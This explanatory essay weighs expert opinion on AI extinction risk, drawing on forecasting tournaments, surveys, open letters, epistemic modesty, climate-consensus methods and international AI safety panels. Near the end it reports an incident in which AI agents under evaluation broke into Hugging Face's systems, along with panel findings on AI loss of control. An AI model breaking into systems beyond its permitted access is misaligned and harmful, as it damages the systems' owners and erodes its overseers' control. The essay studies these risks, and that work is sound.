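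The first two rows are the most informative, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people whose predictions come true. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this works badly for extinction because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Forecasters also could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

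The institute therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various threats, made forecasts in four stages over four months. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. They could earn money for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone who knew a decisive argument had a good reason to share it.

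*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute later brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, and had them look for the events before 2030 that would most change their estimates. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

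These estimates may have other flaws, but the two groups did not copy each other. If each had only lacked facts that the other knew, four months of paid argument should have brought them closer. More likely, they disagree about how to judge a danger with no precedent. A superforecaster may start from how rarely predicted disasters happen, while an AI expert may start from what a system more capable than humans could do. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and looking up more facts would not settle which is better.

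*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among the audience at a Harvard event rose from about 50% to about 70% after a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation and some questions. Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The speaker, Nate Soares, also co-wrote the study, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the moderator did raise counterarguments. Still, an hour with a persuasive advocate seems to move newcomers much more than four months of debate moves people who already have a view.

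### Who has been right so far?

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

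More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The researchers in the ESPAI also underestimated progress. In the 2024 round, their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

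Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions, so the superforecasters' 0.38% still deserves some weight. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less change than specialists do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalls but less accurate when it takes off.

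The four AI results also count as fewer than four independent failures, because all of them depended on how fast language models would improve. Someone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then with the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives. Underestimating the speed of progress mainly makes the first number too low. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 50% chance of arrival by a 0.76% chance of extinction given arrival. Even if arrival were certain, the estimate would only double, to 0.76%. Correcting the chance of arrival could alone raise the estimate to the experts' 3% only if the superforecaster had put that chance below about 13%. Faster progress could also raise the second number by leaving less time to make AI safe, but how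 much is part of what the two groups disagree about.

People who are good at predicting benchmarks may not be good at predicting AI's effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

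The more alarmed forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. That is a respectable result for such a bold forecast, but the scenario's account of what superintelligence would do remains untested.

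### Whom should a layperson believe?

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how laypeople can choose between experts when they can't judge the evidence directly. He lists five things they can look at: how well each side argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, what interests or biases might sway them, and how often they have been right before.

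On AI risk, these tests make it easier to reject bad arguments than to decide whose estimate is right. The first test works well on Etzioni's exchange with Dafoe and Russell, since a reader with no technical knowledge can see that he left their main objection unanswered. It works less well on the tournament, where both sides had months to reply and neither persuaded the other. Counting experts favors the researchers ESPAI surveyed, but Goldman warned that extra believers add little if they only repeat what others say. Credentials favor no single group, because the surveyed researchers know machine learning, superforecasters know forecasting, and safety leaders know the arguments about extinction. All of them may be biased. Safety leaders run organizations that exist because of the danger, and many AI researchers earn their living by building the technology. Track records favor AI experts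 on the speed of progress, but nobody has a track record on extinction.

Gregory Lewis, a physician who has also worked on biosecurity, proposed a simpler policy in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Epistemic modesty means giving one's own view little or no extra weight against the views of equally or better informed people. Lewis argues that people should mostly set aside which argument they find convincing and adopt something like an idealized consensus of experts. His main reason is symmetry. If two equally capable people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, neither should favor their own just because it is theirs. A person can still form and share an independent opinion, as long as they don't bet on it against better-informed people.

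This is sensible advice for someone new to the subject, but it doesn't determine which experts to include. If a layperson leaves out the Harvard audience and averages the other four medians in the table, the answer is 8.3%. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high number, is 3.5%. Without the safety leaders, these fall to 2.8% and 1.8%. The questions differed, so none of these figures measures the risk, but they show that a modest person still has to choose which experts to include and how to average them, and that those choices can change the answer more than fourfold.

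Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-wrote the book discussed at Harvard, argued against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He holds that an expert consensus deserves trust only where the experts have good incentives to be right. A stock's market price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. But Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years at great cost, and that an outsider could reasonably say so because its officials did not personally gain from getting the policy right. He also objects that modesty, applied consistently, would stop people who do know better from acting on what they know.

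His point about incentives applies to every row of the table. Researchers advance by publishing papers and building systems, and nobody's career depends on the accuracy of their estimate for 2100. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it doesn't make a newcomer's own judgment more reliable. The newcomers at Harvard were free to judge the arguments for themselves, and most moved toward the speaker they had just heard.

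Lewis's policy is therefore safer for someone without the time to study the arguments in depth, provided they keep a wide range of estimates rather than a single average. Even the least worried group in the table gave AI about a 1 in 260 chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is far too high to ignore. The only group with a median near one half was made up of people who had bought the book or come to hear about it, and their answers are no reason for anyone else to think extinction likely.

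## What do signed statements and official panels show about consensus?

Unlike a survey, a signed statement records only the people who agree with it. The best-known statement about AI risk is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

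The Center wanted to create common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. If enough colleagues do the same, each will think they are the only one worried. A public list of names fixes this, because everyone who reads it knows that others have read it too.

### What the 2023 list can prove

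The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organizers confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signers came from outside the field, including climate scientists, a congressman and a former president of Estonia.

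The list is excellent evidence that serious AI experts take the risk of extinction seriously. A handful of such names would have shown that, and several hundred AI researchers and developers signed.

A signed statement can't show what share of experts agree with it, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. Suppose 500 of the signers were active AI researchers. AI Impacts found about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, so those signers would make up at most 2.5% of that group. The rest might have agreed but never heard of the statement, or they might have read it and refused to sign. Many people can even sign a statement that most experts reject. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees have signed the Oregon Petition, which says there is no convincing evidence of catastrophic global warming, but nearly all climate scientists think they are wrong.

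The statement also gives no probability, mechanism or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 90%. This helped the Center collect names, but the signatures support only a very general claim. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signers had compared priorities, not the size of the risks. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, which is an appeal to popularity.

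### Objections to the statement

Martyn Thomas, a computing professor, found it unusual for technology leaders to ask for more regulation of their own businesses, and warned of "anti-competitive special pleading". Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. This is a good reason to give the company heads' signatures less weight, but it doesn't explain why Russell signed, or Andrew Barto, a retired professor, or Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

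Others called the statement a distraction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz worried that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems that some company heads would rather not face, such as the erosion of democracy. Even if she was right, the statement could still be true. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had said in the press release that society must address present harms as well. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested Véliz's worry in experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms.

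Some experts rejected the claim outright. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has also dismissed such fears. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor, complained that the statement did not describe a single scenario that could kill eight billion people. That is true of the one-sentence statement, but some signers, including Russell, had described their concerns at length elsewhere.

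Neither these critics nor the signers can show how many researchers agree with them. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* quoted ten academics, including Thomas, Véliz, Sharkey and Cristianini. Only two of the ten flatly denied the threat. One of the others agreed that society should discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction, and another said that planning for much more powerful systems should start now.

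### The other letters

Two months before the Center's statement, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Signatures were poorly checked at first, and LeCun's name appeared on the list without his consent. Bengio and Russell signed, but so did many members of the public, who had no special knowledge of whether a six-month pause would help.

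The institute launched another statement in October 2025, which Bloomberg covered under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. They included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, of whom only Hinton had won for work on AI. Such a varied list is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but weaker evidence about the technology, since most signers knew no more about it than other well-informed people.

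*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Max Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do want a ban. The 95% seems to be everyone in a poll except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, while 64% thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

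The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. This is an unusual use of consensus, because the signers don't need to show that experts agree on the danger. The ban would stay as long as experts disagreed, even if most of them thought superintelligence was safe. Whether it is sensible to put the burden of proof on those who think it is safe depends on how much risk to accept, and counting experts won't settle that. The statement also leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists.

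In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the statement does not mention extinction.

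These signers, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, work with models the public hasn't seen, so they were better placed than almost anyone to know how quickly AI was taking over AI research. They had no comparable advantage in judging whether governments could enforce a slowdown. Even for this group, nobody reported how many of the signers' colleagues had declined to sign.

### How one researcher's estimate became an industry's

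In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that his post passed 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

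Hubinger's "we" referred to the company's staff, but the 10% was his own estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* correctly attributed the number to one person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the public as asking why we are racing toward a technology "its own builders believe could destroy us". It added that other prominent figures had given similar odds. One of its examples was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but his 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

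The estimate was also more alarming than the usual survey figure. Hubinger's estimate was for the death of all humans within ten years, while the median researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public takes a number from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI.

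Coxon and Hubinger may have been right about their colleagues. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks's statement is some evidence, because insiders hear what colleagues say in private. But people who work on AI safety probably talk mostly to others who do, and "could" can refer to even a very small probability. An anonymous poll of all staff at the leading companies would be much better evidence.

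### Is there "a broad consensus in the field"?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. In making their case they assert "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. They offer four main pieces of evidence about researchers:

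- A paper by 25 authors, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It shows that its authors are worried, but its abstract acknowledges a lack of consensus about how exactly such risks arise and how to manage them.
- The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which doesn't mention misaligned AI and can't show what share of the field agrees.
- Bengio's own estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, which is one person's opinion.
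- The ESPAI result that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave a lower probability.

Together these items are weaker evidence of consensus than they look, because Bengio was involved in three of the four. Scher and colleagues also quote the heads of AI companies, who are not a representative sample of the field either, and write in their introduction that experts differ in their assessment of the situation.

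The claim is fairly modest, and none of this makes it false. Better evidence was available, such as the 70% in the ESPAI who wanted more priority for safety research and the 78% in Field's small survey who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures would support a claim about "most AI researchers who answered surveys", but not a claim of consensus. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the 2023 statement and the ESPAI for the view that losing control of AI could be as severe as human extinction, and attributes that view to "a large number of AI researchers", a description the evidence supports.

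### What climate researchers counted

Researchers have measured the consensus on climate change by counting papers. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003. She found that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none disagreed.

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) classified 11,944 abstracts by their position on human-caused global warming. About 33% agreed that humans are causing warming, 0.7% rejected the claim, 0.3% were uncertain, and 66% took no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas et al., 2021) found only four skeptical papers in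 a random sample of 3,000.

Critics of the 97% figure objected that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, so only a third had endorsed the consensus. Cook's team replied that scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. When the team asked authors to rate their own papers, more than half of those whose abstracts took no position said that the full paper endorsed the view that humans are causing warming. Surveys of scientists have found similar agreement. In one from 2009, 75 of 77 climate specialists said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures.

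AI researchers could copy much of this method. They could state one precise claim, choose which papers to count before looking at them, and report how many reject the claim or ignore it. But papers that take no position would be hard to interpret. A paper on faster image recognition doesn't mention extinction because that isn't its subject, so we can't infer its authors' views from the omission. Leaving such papers out wouldn't solve the problem, since most people who write about extinction from AI already take it seriously. A count might show 97% agreement among them even if most of the field had never considered the question.

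The climate consensus also concerns a different kind of claim, the cause of a warming that scientists can measure. Temperature records, ice cores and physics all support the same answer. Extinction from AI would be an unprecedented future event, and climate scientists disagree much more about comparable questions, such as the chance that warming causes civilization to collapse.

### The IPCC and its imitators

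The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence rather than counting papers or votes. For the scientific part of its latest assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors reviewed more than 14,000 sources and received about 78,000 comments from experts and governments. The authors label important findings with a level of confidence, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is, or with a term for a defined probability, such as "likely" for at least 66%. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists make sure it stays consistent with the full report.

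This is slow, but it lets readers see a consensus form. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. By 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". However, *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) argued that the search for common ground had led the IPCC to understate extreme possibilities, such as rapid loss of ice sheets. The same tendency would be a serious weakness in a body assessing AI, because the main dispute there is about an extreme possibility.

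Several people have proposed an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2023 a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an international panel on AI safety inspired by the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on the task of building consensus.

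The International AI Safety Report, which countries commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, comes closest on safety. Bengio chairs it. According to the UK government's notice on its procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should seek consensus but also explain where and why experts disagree, and they can record dissenting views. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Contributors included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology".

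The report has consistently recorded disagreement about loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". The January 2025 edition found broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but opinions about the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose title refers to a consensus on what to study, quotes this passage to show that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts' views on the likelihood still vary widely in the 2026 edition.

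### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. These findings concern current safeguards, so experts can check them far more easily than a forecast of extinction.

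The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" among themselves, but none of them has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether all 40 members accept a given sentence or only most do. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and accuses the panel of playing down the disagreements. It also criticizes the panel for naming its funders without giving amounts and for not publishing members' interests, though it says this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

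That month the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel's findings don't need UN approval, so governments cannot weaken them as they might an IPCC summary, but governments haven't committed themselves to the findings either.

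Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so its findings, those of the International AI Safety Report and the open letters he signed are not fully independent of one another. But both bodies include many people who did not sign those letters, so their agreement is more informative than another signed letter would be. The UN panel's next annual report is due by May 2027. It could show how far the agreement extends by giving a level of confidence for each finding and explaining any dissent.
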